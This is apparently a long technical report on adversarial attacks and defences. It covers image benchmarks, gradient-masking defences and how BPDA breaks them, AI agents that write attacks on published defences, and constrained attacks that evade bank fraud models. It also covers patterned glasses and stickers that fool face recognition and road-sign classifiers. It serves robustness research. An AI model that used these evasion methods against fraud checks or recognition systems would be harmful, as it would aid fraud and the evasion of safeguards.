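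Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 53%. The leading networks reached 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The 2024 leader, which was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, was still first in spring 2026. The gap between top networks can be tiny. On ImageNet, the first network beats the second by six of the 5,000 test images.

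The table understates the accuracy lost to hardening on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The hardened network is only 1.1 points behind the undefended one, but the undefended network is much smaller and far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with stronger baselines. The best undefended classifiers are right on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% of ImageNet images. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust network therefore makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as the best undefended one.

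Part of this gap comes from differences in design and training data. For 90 of the models, Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same design without hardening, which allows a fairer estimate of how much hardening reduces accuracy. With the budgets in the table, the average loss was about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. It was 14 points on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes.

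Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attackers turn up. Hardening the ResNet-50 in the table costs 12.5 points on ordinary images and gains 35 points on attacked ones. If attackers alter a share *q* of all images, the hardened network makes fewer mistakes overall only when

34.96*q* > 12.50(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must exceed 26%. If a mistake on an attacked image costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the hardened network is the better choice once attackers alter about 0.4% of images. The experiment supplies the accuracies in this calculation, but the company has to find *q* and the costs elsewhere. It also has to expect the right kind of attack, since some networks hardened against small pixel changes do worse than undefended ones on foggy pictures.

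### Defences that only hid the gradient

RobustBench has strict rules because of a long series of failed defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Breaking one defence no longer impresses researchers much, so they tend to publish attacks that break many at once.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each defence's creators argued, without a mathematical proof, that it withstood white-box attacks. Seven defences relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Keeping to the limits that each paper had set for attackers, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. They reduced accuracy to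 between 0% and 9% for the six, not counting any adversarial training that the papers had added, and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy, close to what they had reported.

Researchers call a gradient masked when it gives an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 130 to 131 leaves the rounded value at 128, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a change. But raising a pixel from 135 to 137 moves the rounded value from 128 to 144. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can still change most of what the classifier receives, if they can work out which pixels to change.

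Athalye and colleagues solved this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They ran each image through the real defence to get its answer, but calculated the gradient as if the rounding step had left the image unchanged. If *g* is the defensive step and *f* the classifier behind it, the approximation is

∇ₓ*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ the gradient of *f* at the point *g*(*x*)

This works when *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, as it must be for the defence to keep the picture recognisable. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors have little effect over many steps.

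Some defences shrink or shift the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient from one run may be misleading in the next. The attacker can calculate gradients for many random versions and follow their average. Other defences process the image repeatedly, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through the repetitions. The attacker can avoid calculating a gradient through this processing by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

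Masked gradients often produce odd test results. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no budget limit still fails on some images, even though it could replace the whole picture.
- Random changes, tried 100,000 times or more, find errors that a gradient attack with the same budget missed.
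- A much larger budget does not increase the success rate.

In each case, an attacker with an advantage does no better than one without it, or does worse, so the attack is probably at fault and the defence's good score is little evidence that it works. Athalye and colleagues warn that checking for these signs may miss some masked gradients.

### Why a defence needs an adaptive attack

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks cannot show that it works, because it may block only those attacks. In an adaptive attack, the researcher studies the defence's code, finds the part that stops the usual methods and designs a way round it, as Athalye and colleagues did with the rounding step.

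Croce and colleagues argue that AutoAttack can usually estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks, provided their ranking admits only suitable models. They note that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and differ from one researcher to the next. They still invite outsiders to submit such attacks, and they list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

MeanSparse, a 2024 defence listed on RobustBench, takes a trained network and removes small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, its best CIFAR-10 version had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would be the record. RobustBench reports that an attack with BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack reduced robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, and MeanSparse again ranks just behind the original network. AutoAttack's figures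 were only two or three points too high, so they were a good guide to the general level of robustness, but the improvement they showed for MeanSparse disappeared under a better attack. Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, still uses the 75.28% figure and lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

Defences for language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 such defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

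### AI agents that write attacks

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents, language models that can run code and act on the results, could write them. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image defences, selected 211 with public code and tried to run them. Most did not work even after a few hours of effort. They got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

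The agent could use the defence's source code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It had to produce altered images without exceeding a limit on the changes, which was 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its normal level.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take. Its best results on the 51 research defences in the first version of the study, from March 2025, came with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

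1. It got the classifier to accept an image and return probabilities for 31 defences.
2. It made the calculation suitable for gradients for 22.
3. It carried out a useful single-step attack on 13.
4. It extended this to a successful PGD attack on 11.

Old software and masked gradients were major obstacles. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. When a defence masked its gradients, so that following them did not produce a successful attack, the agent never found the right fix. Giving the agent a published attack on the defence did not help much, which suggests that its successes did not come mainly from remembering old attacks.

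Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences (75%), but only about 13% of the research defences. Success on simplified defences therefore greatly overstates what an agent can do with messy code. Carlini and colleagues also caution that some of the implementations may be weaker than the originals, so an agent's success does not prove that the published method is useless.

The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and the agent needed one or two days to work through all 75 defences on a machine with a single graphics card. At $0.51 per attempt and a success rate of 13%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost roughly $4 for each research defence it broke.

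Carlini and colleagues reported better results in the July 2025 conference version of the study. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the models of late 2026 could probably break well over 37% of the research defences. Agents have also begun to invent general methods of attack. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent designed new algorithms for attacking language models, and the paper argues that defences should at least be tested against such attacks.

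Agents reduce the skill and money an attack requires, but an attacker still needs access. The agents in Carlini and colleagues' tests had the full code and could try as often as they liked. A criminal facing a bank's identity check would normally have to rely on a transfer attack or a few queries. The danger is greater for companies that build their classifiers on public models, because anyone can download the parameters and have an agent attack them. The company can run the same attacks before release, and it also knows the rest of its system.

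## Digital experiments on fraud models

A fraud classifier receives a payment or loan application as a row of named fields, such as an amount, a date and a card type. An attacker can try to lower the fraud score by altering these fields with the same methods that work on photos, but many of the resulting rows would make no sense to a bank. Experiments on fraud models therefore have to check whether an altered record is feasible as well as whether the model misclassifies it.

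### Why a record is not a picture

In a photo, any pixel can take any brightness, whatever the pixels around it do. Fields in a financial record have meanings that restrict their values. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort these restrictions into four kinds:

- The attacker cannot change some fields at all, such as those that the lender fills in.
- Every field has a lowest and a highest possible value.
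- Some fields accept only whole numbers or fixed options. In the loan data they use, the term is either 36 or 60 months.
- Some fields depend on others. For example, nobody can have more open accounts than accounts in total.

The monthly instalment on a loan is a good example of a dependent field. If *L* is the amount, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months, then

instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

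A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attacker lowers the amount to 9,000 at the same rate and term, the instalment must fall to 298.93. A record that shows 9,000 and 332.14 is inconsistent, and a simple check can reject it before it reaches the model. PGD does not enforce the formula linking these fields, so it would produce a matching instalment only by chance.

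Categorical fields cause a similar problem. Models usually represent card type as several columns, with a 1 in the column for the right type and 0 in the others. An attack that adjusts every column slightly can produce a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard, which doesn't correspond to any real card.

### What FraudBench tests

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much these restrictions change the results. They use four public datasets:

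- CCFD, the anonymised card payments described earlier, of which 0.17% are frauds.
- IEEE-CIS, 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% are frauds.
- LCLD, 1.34 million loans from the American company Lending Club, of which 20% ended in default.
- Sparkov, 1.3 million simulated card payments, of which 0.6% are frauds.

They use a tenth of each dataset and keep a fifth of that for testing. They train a small neural network, gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost), and an ensemble that averages their scores with a simpler model's. The main white-box attack is CAPGD, a version of PGD for tabular data. It takes ten steps and may change each numeric feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation.

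The researchers run this attack on the neural network under four sets of rules:

1. In the unconstrained test, the attack may produce any record within the budget.
2. In the filtering test, the researchers run the same attack and then throw away the invalid records.
3. In the repair test, a program corrects the record after each step of the attack, for instance by recalculating the instalment or restoring a single card type.
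4. In the limited-access test, the program makes the same repairs, and the attack may change only the fields that an outsider could influence.

The table shows how many feasible attacks each test produced, averaged over three runs. The test set sizes follow from the shares the researchers kept.

| Dataset | Records tested (approx.) | Filtering | Repair | Limited access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 11,800 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
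| LCLD | 26,800 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 25,900 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

CCFD is missing because its anonymised fields have no known rules to break, so filtering changed nothing.

### Why the limits had opposite effects

On the loan data, an attacker who followed the validity rules from the start could change the model's decision on about 11% of the loans tested. The unconstrained attack ignored those rules, and only about 0.1% of the records that fooled the model (3.7 on average) were valid, so that test alone would make the model look almost safe.

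Barring the attacker from changing the lender's fields raised the count from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, because every altered loan was then valid. Without that restriction, 22% of the altered loans still broke some other rule after repair, since the repair program corrected only the instalment. The attacker could still change fields that borrowers report themselves, such as income and the purpose of the loan, and the model relied on those heavily enough for the attack to work.

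On IEEE-CIS, the same limit reduced the count from 93.7 to 4.3, about one in 2,700 of the payments tested. Much of the information that helps spot fraud in this dataset comes from fields the payment company computes internally. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on the overlap between the fields an attacker can change and the fields the model uses. A bank can reduce that overlap by choosing the model's fields carefully, but the model may lose some accuracy.

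The counts don't translate directly into successful frauds, because they include any changed prediction, even a good loan that the model now rejects, which no fraudster would want. The budget also lets a category column shift by at most 0.1, so the repair program always restores the original category. This rules out easy moves such as swapping one type of card for another, which real fraudsters can often do.

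The benchmark's biggest gap is in its tests of decision trees, the models banks mostly use. CAPGD needs gradients, so Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost with the Square Attack instead, but only in the unconstrained and filtering tests. On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost had the worst PR-AUC of the three models in the unconstrained test (0.037) and the best after filtering (0.548). Only 3% of the altered records were valid, so the higher figure is mostly due to the removal of the invalid ones. Neither result can be used to predict how XGBoost would perform against an attacker who kept the records valid.

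Results also depend on the choice of attack. On CCFD, the Square Attack left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's yes-or-no output, reduced it to 0.002 in a partial check.

### What the defences achieved

Zeng and colleagues also tested defences for the neural network. These are the PR-AUC results, using the limited-access attack on every dataset except CCFD, where they used the unconstrained one:

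| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, input clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

On the loan data, ranking loans at random would score about 0.20. The undefended network scored 0.105 under attack, close to the lowest possible value, so it ranked most bad loans as safer than good ones. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316, slightly above the undefended network's score on unaltered records.

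The recovery is surprisingly complete, but the network was both trained and tested on CAPGD examples, so a different attack might do much better against it. Zeng and colleagues leave tests with stronger search methods to future work.

Input clipping pulls any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It does not stop an attack that moves numbers by a tenth of a standard deviation. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov the network did worse with clipping, possibly because extreme values are useful signs of fraud. The CCFD results are too noisy to rank the defences, since each test set contained only about ten frauds.

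### Stronger attacks on tables

CAPGD comes from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, where Simonetto and colleagues designed it to look for errors and valid records at the same time. The attack gives each record a penalty that measures how far it is from obeying the rules. For the two rules on loan terms and accounts, the penalty is

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

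A record with a 40-month term and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. At each step, CAPGD adjusts the record to increase the model's loss minus this penalty, and it halves its step size when progress stalls. It also recalculates fields that must match a formula exactly, such as the instalment.

A gradient-based search can still get stuck where every nearby record is invalid. Simonetto and colleagues therefore added MOEVA, an evolutionary search that keeps a population of altered records and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. The combined attack, CAA, first tries CAPGD, the faster gradient-based attack, and uses MOEVA only on records where CAPGD fails.

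Two older gradient attacks had almost no effect on five neural networks trained on the loan data. CAPGD reduced one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, and CAA reduced it to zero. Before CAPGD and CAA, a bank could have run the existing attacks and wrongly concluded that its model was robust.

In *TabularBench* (2024), Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy used CAA to test more than 200 neural networks on five datasets. On the loan data, the attacks started only from bad loans that the network had rejected, which is closer to a fraudster's goal than FraudBench's count of any changed prediction. The loan results below give the share of bad loans that each network rejected.

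| Network | Normal training, no attack | Normal training, CAA | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After normal training, the networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered loans, but under attack one still rejected more than half of the bad loans while three rejected fewer than 3%. Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more resistant to attack but made STG and TabNet unusable. The hardened TabNet approved every bad loan, altered or not. A bank that uses this defence has to check the hardened model on ordinary records before relying on it.

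Simonetto and colleagues also compared attacks that obeyed the rules with attacks that ignored them. In normally trained networks, resistance to one kind did not predict resistance to the other. A bank that tests its models with an off-the-shelf attack from image research may therefore choose the wrong one.

Decision trees are also vulnerable to CAA, because MOEVA needs no gradients. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that on the loan data, the attack cut the accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, from 64.6% to 27.5%. The forest was still more robust than most of the neural networks.

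### Attacks that transfer between fraud models

CAA needs access to the target model's outputs, and its gradient stage also needs the parameters. A fraudster who has neither could build a substitute model. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on CCFD in *Foe for Fraud*. They attacked a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and then ran the records that fooled it through a random forest.

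The linear model caught 92% of the frauds in the test set before the attack and 56% after it. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled it, 34 also fooled the forest. The researchers report this as a transfer rate of 94%, but that rate counts only frauds that had already fooled the linear model. The attack started from about 90 frauds that the linear model had caught, so roughly 38% of those fooled both models.

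The result also depends on conditions that favour the attacker. Both models learned from the same payments, and the study of photo classifiers by Alecci and colleagues suggests that real attackers would do worse without that advantage. The attack also made large changes, moving every field by 2.2. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, one anonymised field went from −0.002 to −2.2.

Each anonymised field in CCFD combines several original details of the payment, so nobody outside the organisation that combined them can tell whether any real purchase would produce the altered values. The experiment shows that two different models share a weakness, but not whether a fraudster could exploit it at a shop's checkout.

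### What an attack costs and earns

A budget in standard deviations means little to a criminal. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that a test should count money instead. A fraudster doesn't care whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is "small", only what it costs and whether the payment goes through. If *g* is the gain from a successful fraud and *c* the cost of the changes, the profit is

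*u* = *g* − *c*

and a rational attacker goes ahead only if *u* is large enough. This also allows for the fact that a fraud worth $2,000 justifies more effort than one worth $200.

The attack works on any model that returns a score. It tries every permitted change to a single field, keeps the one that lowers the fraud score most per dollar, and repeats until the model accepts the record or the budget runs out. On IEEE-CIS, the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type. The attack succeeded on 45% of correctly classified records with a budget of $10 per record and on 57% with $30, averaged over a linear model, XGBoost and TabNet.

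TabNet was the most vulnerable model. Nearly every record could become a successful attack, with an average profit of about $125, compared with about $10 for the model least profitable to attack.

These results seem to contradict FraudBench, which found only 4.3 feasible attacks on the same dataset once it limited the attacker's access. The results probably differ because FraudBench's attacker can make only tiny numerical changes, while the attacker in this experiment can replace a card type or an email domain. The second assumption is more realistic for a criminal with a supply of stolen cards. However, the dollar costs are Kireev and colleagues' own estimates, and their attack needs a score for each trial change. A shopper learns only whether the payment went through, and the bank may block the card after a few failures.

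Kireev and colleagues compared their defences with the crude alternative of dropping the three fields the attacker can change. Dropping them made the attack impossible but reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% (guessing would score 50%). Adversarial training against an attacker with $1 to spend gave 73% accuracy. Against an attacker with $30, accuracy fell to 66%, so the bank would do better to drop the fields.

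A defence can also be designed for the wrong kind of attacker. On a second dataset, of home loans, one model trained against attackers with a fixed spending limit gave profit-seeking attackers a higher average profit than the undefended model did. Training that allowed for the value of each fraud worked better against profit-seeking attackers and about as well against those with fixed budgets. It still requires the bank to guess what attackers pay and earn.

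### Account history

The public datasets treat each row as complete in itself. In a working system, many fields summarise earlier activity, such as the number of payments made with a card in the past 24 hours. An attacker can't edit that count directly. To raise it from 5 to 12, they would have to make seven more payments, and each would change other fields and give the system another chance to detect the fraud.

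Feedzai, which sells fraud detection to banks, ran an experiment on its own data. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) started with about 180 million transactions from a payment network and kept the 34 million made without a physical card, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Their model used gradient-boosted trees and about 250 fields that experts had designed for a production system.

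The attack changes only what a fraudster controls, and the program works out the effect on the fields that summarise the card's history. If payments on a card total 1,200 over the past hour and the attacker reduces the latest one from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Changing the time of a payment is harder because it alters which earlier payments fall within the hour. Recalculating everything would take too long, so the researchers trained additional models to estimate the new values.

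Each change to a payment has a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts, on a scale where all the changes together cost 100. Disguising the network connection costs 3 and faking the location costs 4. Changing the time costs up to 18, changing the amount costs up to 26, and switching to a different stolen card costs 49. Even a random search with 500 attempts per payment succeeded on 20% to 80% of the frauds it attacked, depending on the cost limit. A real fraudster would arouse suspicion long before the 500th attempt, so success rates in practice are probably lower.

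Melo and colleagues tested attacks on a fraud model that initially caught 58% of frauds while flagging 1% of honest payments. They measured how well the model ranked frauds above honest payments at false alarm rates of 1% or less. Moderate attacks lowered this score by about 30%, and the strongest left the model no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of the damage but made the model 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments.

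As a rough guide, if hardening loses 7% on ordinary frauds and saves 30% on altered ones, it would be worthwhile once altered frauds made up more than about a fifth of all frauds. With a loss of 4%, the break-even point would be about an eighth. A bank would have to estimate the real share from its own cases, and that share would change as criminals learned what worked.

The researchers trained on ten weeks of payments and tested on six later weeks. This imitates a bank's situation better than FraudBench's random split, which mixes payments from all periods. The timing also seems to have affected the result. One hardened model lost only about 1% on unaltered payments in the validation weeks just after training, compared with 4% to 7% in the later test weeks.

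### Attackers and banks that adapt

Banks retrain their models on recent payments, so an undetected fraud enters the new training data as an honest payment. Evasion can therefore poison the retrained model. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated this by adding artificial frauds to more than a million real transfers from an Italian bank, made between 2012 and 2015.

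The simulated criminal has infected a customer's device and can see past transfers. They build a copy of the bank's detector from other data, choose an amount and a time that fit the customer's habits, and test the transfer on the copy. If the copy rejects it, they lower the amount and try again. When the bank accepts a transfer, the criminal waits for the bank to retrain its model and then attempts larger transfers. If the bank detects a single fraud, it protects that customer and the attack on them ends.

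When the criminal had complete knowledge of the bank's system, they stole up to €1 million from 30 customers. When the criminal had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected 55% to 91% of the attacks, but the criminal still stole about €42,000 to €388,000 on average. Some attacks lasted a couple of months before the bank detected them. A detection rate for single payments would not measure these losses, which depend on how long each attack runs and how quickly the amounts grow.

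The bank defended its model by copying honest transfers, altering them as a criminal might, labelling them as frauds and adding the ones that fooled the model to the training data. Against criminals without full knowledge, this reduced the amount stolen by 32% to 96% for most models, and sometimes stopped the attack entirely. It also raised the number of false alarms by 13% to 83%. In the earlier example, an 83% increase would raise false alarms from 998 to about 1,800 per 100,000 payments.

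Paladini and colleagues concede that a criminal would struggle to obtain a suitable set of bank transfer records to build the copy. The frauds are also artificial, so the sums stolen depend on the rules the researchers wrote for the attacker.

A criminal could also learn from the bank's responses without copying its model. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, suits this problem well because each accepted or declined payment gives the program feedback. Zeng and colleagues mention such attackers in their review of earlier work, but none of FraudBench's attacks learns this way.

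### Human reviewers and a production system

An altered payment that fools the model may still look strange to a person. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony took this into account in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), an early study of attacks on financial records. They adapted three image attacks to leave fixed fields alone, produce realistic values and avoid the fields that staff usually check. All three attacks had a 100% success rate on a small public set of German loan applications, and one changed 64% fewer of the fields that people check than its original version did.

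They then tried altered frauds on a real fraud detection system in production, a rare kind of test, and the system accepted 13.6% of them. The drop from 100% suggests that laboratory success rates can greatly exaggerate the danger, although the two tests used different data and models, which may also explain the gap. Every fraud detector misses some fraud, so the 13.6% should also be compared with the share of unaltered frauds that the system already accepted. The figure comes from one system in 2021 and does not show the rate at a bank today.

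Cartella and colleagues designed their attacks to be hard for people to notice, but the number of altered fields measures this only indirectly. A direct test would show fraud analysts both altered and ordinary cases and record which ones they stopped. The analysts would also need the customer's history and the option to phone the customer, as they have at work. Reviewers can still catch only the cases that reach them. In the simulation of the Italian bank, staff reviewed only transfers that the model had flagged, so they never saw the frauds it missed.

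## Physical attacks on face recognition and object detection

A fraudster can type false details straight into a loan application, but someone who wants to fool a camera usually has to change the scene in front of it. They might wear patterned glasses, carry a printed sheet or put stickers on a road sign. The attacker has very little control over how the camera turns that scene into an image.

### What printing and photographing do to an attack

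In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) always fooled a face recognition model when they could change every pixel of a face in a photo, and the average change was only 1.7 brightness levels. Printing and scanning a pattern added an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as large.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list further obstacles for someone who attacks a road sign:

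- The car's distance and angle to the sign change constantly, and so do the light and the weather.
- The attacker can alter the sign but not the background.
- The changes have to be large enough for a camera to register.
- Printers can produce only some colours, and they get those slightly wrong.

Physical attackers therefore make large, visible changes to a small area. The glasses in Sharif and colleagues' main experiments cover about 6.5% of the face image, and the attacker may give those pixels any printable colour. The attacker is limited by how strange the result looks to bystanders, which is much harder to quantify than ε.

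To find a pattern that survives printing, Sharif and colleagues looked for the one that minimises

total loss for the target person over many photos of the attacker + κ₁ × roughness + κ₂ × unprintability

where κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each penalty. Roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras capture sharp contrasts badly. Unprintability takes each colour *c* in the pattern and multiplies its distances from 30 colours that the printer can produce:

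|*c* − *p*₁| × |*c* − *p*₂| × … × |*c* − *p*₃₀|

The product is close to zero if *c* is near any one of the thirty, so the search moves towards colours the printer can reproduce.

### Searching over many simulated views

A pattern calculated from a single photo may stop working as soon as the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the movement into the search, a method they call expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the surface pattern *x′* that maximises

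average over *t* of [log *P*(target | *t*(*x′*)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*))]

Here *x* is the object's original pattern and *t* is a random view of it, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's target class, *d* measures the visible difference between the two patterns, and λ sets how much that difference counts. In practice, the search takes these steps:

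1. A program renders the object with the current pattern from a batch of random views.
2. It calculates the gradient for each view and averages the results.
3. It adjusts the pattern in the direction of the average, then repeats the process with some new views.

The logarithm heavily penalises patterns that fail from some views. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.60 from both. The first has an average logarithm of −2.31 and the second −0.51, so the search ranks the second higher.

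Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. A baseball with a pattern designed to get it labelled an espresso got that label in 59 photos. The classifier labelled prints without the patterns correctly every time, so the unusual viewpoints did not cause the mistakes.

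The researchers knew the classifier's parameters, and two objects are too few to estimate how often the method works in general. In simulation, they tried 200 combinations of object and target class. The classifier chose the target class in 83% of views on average, though the rate was much lower for a few combinations. They also found that an attack that works across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, which usually makes it more conspicuous.

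### Patterned glasses

Sharif and colleagues had already used a simpler version of this idea on faces. They calculated each pattern for printed eyeglass frames from many photos of the wearer, and moved and rotated the frames slightly at every step of the search. They trained two face recognition models, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143, with three of the researchers in both groups. These three then wore the frames, which cost about $0.22 each to print.

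The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, and the researchers took 30 to 50 photos in each session. When the aim was to avoid recognition, the glasses worked in 97% to 100% of the photos for five of the six pairings of wearer and model. In the sixth pairing, the glasses failed completely until the researchers enlarged the frames to cover 10% of the image, which raised the success rate to 80%. That wearer was the only person with glasses in the smaller model's training photos, so the model probably associated any glasses with him.

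Impersonation was less reliable. In the last column, an attempt counts as a success only if the model's confidence in the target also exceeded 0.85 for the smaller model or 0.90 for the larger one.

| Wearer | Model | Target | Success, no threshold | Success, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 people | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C | 10 people | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
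| A | 143 people | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 people | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 143 people | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The average falls from 68% to 54% with the threshold, but the more useful result is that success varied greatly with the choice of target. A criminal who would accept any of 143 accounts can choose an easier face than one who wants a particular account.

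The photos of one wearer in one session are very similar, so 100% success means that one pairing worked, and there were only six pairings. The models also chose the most likely name from a short list, whereas a bank's identity check compares one face with one photo and adds a liveness check. The researchers tested Face++, a commercial face recognition service, only digitally, without printing the glasses. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded, with an average of 25 to 134 queries.

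### Newer attacks on face recognition

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide faces from recognition systems, describes later attacks that use stickers, patterned fabric masks, and glasses that a generative network designs to resemble real eyewear. One method reconstructs the whole face in 3D so that the search for an adversarial pattern can vary the viewpoint and lighting realistically.

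*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) cites results for a fabric mask that uses the same pattern for every wearer. The mask lowered the average similarity score from ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, by 0.554 on a scale from −1 to 1. A drop of that size would take a genuine match from 0.70 to about 0.15. With security cameras, the rate of re-identification fell to 3.34%. Any mask covers half the face, so the pattern accounts only for the drop beyond what a plain mask would cause.

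According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), recent physical attacks often need special equipment, a fabricated object or a separate calculation for each person. Examples include a 3D-printed surface worn on the face and a projector that shines a pattern onto it. Wearing a scarf and a hat would probably be easier for someone who only wants to avoid a camera briefly.

An attack's success also depends on the type of camera. Some face recognition systems use near-infrared light instead of visible light. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) explains that attacks made for visible light transfer poorly to these systems, partly because of the filters in front of the sensor. These systems are still vulnerable to attackers who plan for near-infrared. The same paper develops an attack, invisible to people nearby, specifically for near-infrared models,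 and describes earlier work with printed glasses.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues chose to attack road sign classifiers partly because road signs are a harder test than faces in a windowless room, since the camera approaches at speed and nobody controls the light. They built one classifier for 17 kinds of American road sign, with 91% accuracy, and another for German signs with American stop signs swapped in, with 95.7% accuracy. They then designed black and white stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art and were meant to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

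Their search combined simulated changes with real photos of signs from different distances and angles, since simulations can miss physical effects. They tested the altered signs from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. An altered image counted as a success only if the classifier had read the unaltered sign correctly under matching conditions.

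| Attack | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Stickers that imitated the graffiti words "LOVE" and "HATE" had a 67% success rate from the fixed positions. Even with the more successful abstract stickers, the American classifier's confidence in the speed limit was below 0.5 in 4 of the 15 positions. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected those four readings, but the car would still have missed the stop sign.

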